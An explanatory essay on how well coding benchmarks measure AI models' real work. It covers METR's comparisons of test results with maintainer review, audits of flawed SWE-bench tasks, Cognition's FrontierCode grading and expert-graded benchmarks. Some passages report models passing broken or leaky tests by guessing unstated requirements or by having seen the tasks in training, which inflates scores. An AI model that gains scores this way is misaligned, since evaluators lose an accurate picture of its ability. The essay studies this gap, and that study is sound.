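Tests check only part of what programmers want. On shared software projects, a contributor proposes a change in a *pull request*, and the project's *maintainers* decide whether to merge it into the main program. They look for readable code, documentation and new tests, as well as a working fix.

In August 2025 METR compared the two standards on 18 tasks from two large projects. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the original developers' tests in 38% of its attempts. METR's staff then reviewed 15 of its changes, including four that had passed, and found that none was ready to merge. All four passing changes lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation and one didn't implement its main function properly. The staff estimated that fixing each of the four would take 26 minutes on average. The original tasks had taken maintainers an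 average of 1.3 hours.

Apart from errors in the main function, the faults were about as common in changes that passed the tests as in those that failed. With only 15 changes this is uncertain, but it suggests that test results reveal little about the qualities that tests don't measure.

METR followed with a larger study, *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026). Four maintainers reviewed 296 AI-written changes for 95 problems from SWE-bench Verified, without knowing who had written each one. They also reviewed 47 human-written changes that their projects had already merged, and accepted only 68% of them. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 68% to adjust for the maintainers' strictness, so a model with 34% of its changes accepted would score 50%.

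Even after this adjustment, the models scored 24 points lower when judged by the maintainers than by the tests, and the maintainers would not have merged about half of the changes that passed the tests. Some of these had poor style, some broke other code and some didn't solve the problem. The models had only one attempt and no feedback, whereas human contributors usually revise their work after a review. METR thinks better instructions could fix many of the faults, so the result shows how much test scores overstate the usefulness of a first draft.

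The study also gives evidence of progress on qualities the tests didn't check. Claude 4 Opus had only slightly more changes accepted than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but many of its changes failed only on code quality where the older model's had failed the tests. Claude 4.5 Sonnet then improved mainly in code quality.

### Tests that are wrong about working code

Tests also give wrong results on the part of a program they are supposed to check. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 of the benchmark's 500 problems. These were problems that an earlier OpenAI model had failed to solve consistently. At least six engineers reviewed each one. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of the 138, mostly tests that required one particular implementation or a feature the description didn't mention. For example, one problem's tests required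 a function called "get_annotation", a name that isn't in the description.

The flawed problems make up at least 16% of the whole benchmark, more than the 5% to 10% that Epoch AI had estimated. OpenAI also found that every leading model it examined could reproduce the original repair or exact details of the description for some problems, which means those problems were in the models' training data. In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro.

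OpenAI later withdrew that recommendation too. According to its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's tasks are broken. The best score had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. But a model that solved every sound task and no broken one would score only about 70%, so the top model must have passed around a third of the broken tasks. This is possible because some tests accept incomplete work and a model can sometimes guess an unstated requirement. Leaky tests did little harm as a training reward in Zhang's small experiment, but they can still make a model look better than it is.

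### Making maintainers' standards checkable

Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, tried to turn maintainers' judgement into an automatic check. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes 150 tasks written by maintainers, who spent more than 40 hours on each. That is over 6,000 hours of preparation, or almost a million dollars at $160 an hour. Once the tasks are written, a computer can grade any number of attempts.

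The grading combines several verifiers. Ordinary tests check whether the program works. Another check runs the model's own tests on the unrepaired program, where they should fail, because a test that passes there can't detect the bug. Programs check that the change doesn't modify unrelated files, and an LLM judge assesses readability and design. A change scores zero if it violates any requirement the maintainer considers essential.

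One task asked for a single function to handle every warning message. Claude Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line of a long warning but printed the rest the old way. The program behaved correctly, but if someone later changed where warnings go, only the first line of this one would move. The maintainer had listed handling every warning through the function as an essential requirement, so the model failed the task.

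Opus 4.8 scored 13.4% on the 50 hardest tasks and 51.8% on the full set. The Decoder's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 with major gains* reports that Fable 5 scored 29.3% on the hardest tasks, more than twice Opus 4.8's score. It also scored 80.3% on SWE-Bench Pro, compared with 69.2% for Opus 4.8. Models therefore did much worse on hard tasks by the maintainers' standard, but they were improving by that standard too.

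Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) introduced larger tasks in October, with more essential requirements and more emphasis on thoroughness. For instance, if a user reports a bug in one part of a program and the same bug exists in a similar part, a thorough model fixes both. The new version separated models that had scored about the same on the previous one:

| Model | FrontierCode 1.1 | FrontierCode 2.0 | Points lost |
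|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% | 9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% | 10.5 |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% | 19.0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 26.3% | 21.2 |
| Kimi K3 | 44.2% | 17.7% | 26.5 |

Claude Fable 5.2 scored 49.1% in November, the best result in the comparison published with Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). So the strongest public models still get only about half of the available score.

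FrontierCode belongs to Greenblatt's middle level because the grader has a list of requirements that the model isn't given. The model has to infer what the maintainer would want before it can check its work. The larger drops on version 2.0 could mean that weaker models are bad at inferring these requirements, but the tasks also got longer, and Cognition didn't report the two effects separately.

### A sudden jump or a steady rise

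A pass mark can make gradual progress look sudden. One researcher asked 12 OpenAI models, from GPT-3 to GPT-5.6, to reproduce an experiment from a 2018 paper on AI safety. In the experiment, two programs argue about which digit an image shows, one for the correct digit and the other for a wrong one. They take turns revealing pixels to a judge, which sees only six. The researcher gave each model three attempts and scored every attempt against 14 requirements.

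The number of requirements met had been rising since GPT-3.5. For example, GPT-4.1 and o3 wrote programs that looked mostly right but contained small errors, such as a missing minus sign that turned the two opponents into partners. Almost every attempt still failed as a whole until GPT-5, when most began to succeed, and all three of GPT-5.6's attempts worked. The ability therefore seems to appear all at once if we count only complete successes.

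When a model passes a task only by meeting every requirement, steady improvement on the individual requirements can leave the overall pass rate near zero for years and then raise it quickly. If a model meets each of 14 requirements 80% of the time, independently of the others, it meets all of them only 4% of the time. At 90% the figure is 23%, and at 99% it is 87%.

One task can show that this happens, but not how often. It was also a coding task with a published description, and later models might have seen other people's versions of it in training. Writing the 14 requirements depended on already knowing a correct program. Nobody could write a similar list for choosing a research problem, because people don't know in advance what a successful choice looks like.

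The same effect may have exaggerated Greenblatt's gap, since a time horizon is also measured by whether a model completes whole tasks. A small difference in how reliably a model completes each step can make a large difference to the length of project it can finish.

### Work that experts grade

Outside programming, the most direct evidence comes from people who judge a model's work as they would a colleague's. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that Epoch AI tried six models on tasks from its staff's work. None of them, including the two that top Epoch's index of AI capabilities, met the standard it expects of employees. Here too, progress could be missed if models are judged only against a single pass mark.

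Experts in various occupations write the tasks for OpenAI's benchmark GDPval, and trained reviewers grade the results as a whole. OpenAI calls this approach "resource-intensive". Artificial Analysis runs a version called GDPval-AA, in which a language model grades the results. *Behold Mythos!* reports that Fable 5 set a new record on it in June. CodingFleet's *Claude Fable 5 complete review* gives its rating as 1932, compared with 1890 for Opus 4.8. The ratings work like those in chess, so a lead of 42 points means the grader should prefer Fable 5's work to Opus 4.8's about 56% of the time.

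That looks like a smaller improvement than the one between the same two models on SWE-Bench Pro, where the share of failed tasks fell by about a third. But a chess-style rating and a pass rate have no common unit. The comparison is also better evidence of what a language model prefers than of what experts would accept.

METR's study of pull requests allows a fairer comparison of pace, because tests and maintainers judged the same changes. Between mid-2024 and late 2025, the adjusted share of changes that maintainers accepted rose 9.6 percentage points a year more slowly than the share that passed the tests, but this difference was not statistically significant at the usual threshold. Among models that were the best available at their release, the difference was only 4.1 points a year, with a standard error of 12.1. There is therefore only weak evidence that the gap between maintainers' approval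 and test scores is growing, although the evidence that the gap exists is strong.

In Greenblatt's experience, models often make poor choices when the right one isn't obvious, and their judgement in such cases is improving substantially more slowly than their general ability to carry out tasks. One explanation he considers is that good judgement comes either from reinforcement learning in the same field or from the initial training on text, and he estimates that progress in that initial training is two to three times slower than overall AI progress.

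### What benchmarks leave out

The benchmarks contain little work that is hard to evaluate. *Benchmarking real work* argues that HCAST, one of the task sets behind METR's time horizons, includes too few "fuzzy" tasks, because tasks that are hard to grade rarely get into a benchmark. Long projects contain more of this work than short ones, so the benchmarks may overstate what models can do on long projects in particular.

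Other benchmarks have similar filters. METR's 2025 study used only problems for which the original developers had written tests. Epoch AI's collection of unsolved mathematics problems includes only those whose solutions a program can verify, and Epoch's head of benchmarking says that finding suitable problems is the main bottleneck. These filters leave few measurements of the work hardest to check.

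*Benchmarking real work* proposes collecting fuzzy tasks from engineers' normal work. Before starting a job, an engineer would save a copy of the program and a rough description of the goal. Afterwards, a language model would turn these into precise instructions and conditions for an LLM judge. Because the engineer would have just done the same work, they could check the conditions, or grade a model's attempt directly, much faster than a stranger could.

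### Other advantages that code has

Models might have improved fastest at programming even if code were no easier to check than other work. Public projects give AI developers an enormous amount of code to train on, often with both the original problem and its fix. OpenAI notes that many companies train on the projects that SWE-bench takes its tasks from. AI companies also sell coding tools and employ programmers who notice when the tools fail. Karpathy's remark that models get good at what "labs care" about applies to code as much as to chess.

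Commercial value also affects what researchers measure. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) tests models on 206 tasks from fields chosen because AI should have the most impact there, including law, chip design and finance. GPT-6.2 Astra came first overall but did badly at software engineering. Easy checks are most common in software engineering and are available to every developer, so they can't explain why the leading model was weak there.

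Comparing two standards for the same code removes some of these confounds. The models in METR's study had the same training and investment behind them whether a test or a maintainer judged their changes, so the general popularity of coding can't explain why so many changes that passed the tests were unacceptable to maintainers. However, companies may have put more effort into making code work than into making it readable. Verification cost is still the underlying cause if they did so because readability is harder to score, but the cause is demand if they did so because customers mostly care whether a program runs.

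AI research is a second useful comparison, because AI companies have strong reasons to automate their own work. Greenblatt judges that little of this work is easy to verify, since it tends to require either expensive experiments or good judgement about which ones to run. When he tried to automate small safety research projects, poor judgement was the biggest obstacle. Strong demand has evidently not been enough to remove this obstacle. But a lack of suitable data could also be responsible, because published papers mostly describe the experiments researchers chose to run and seldom explain why they rejected others.
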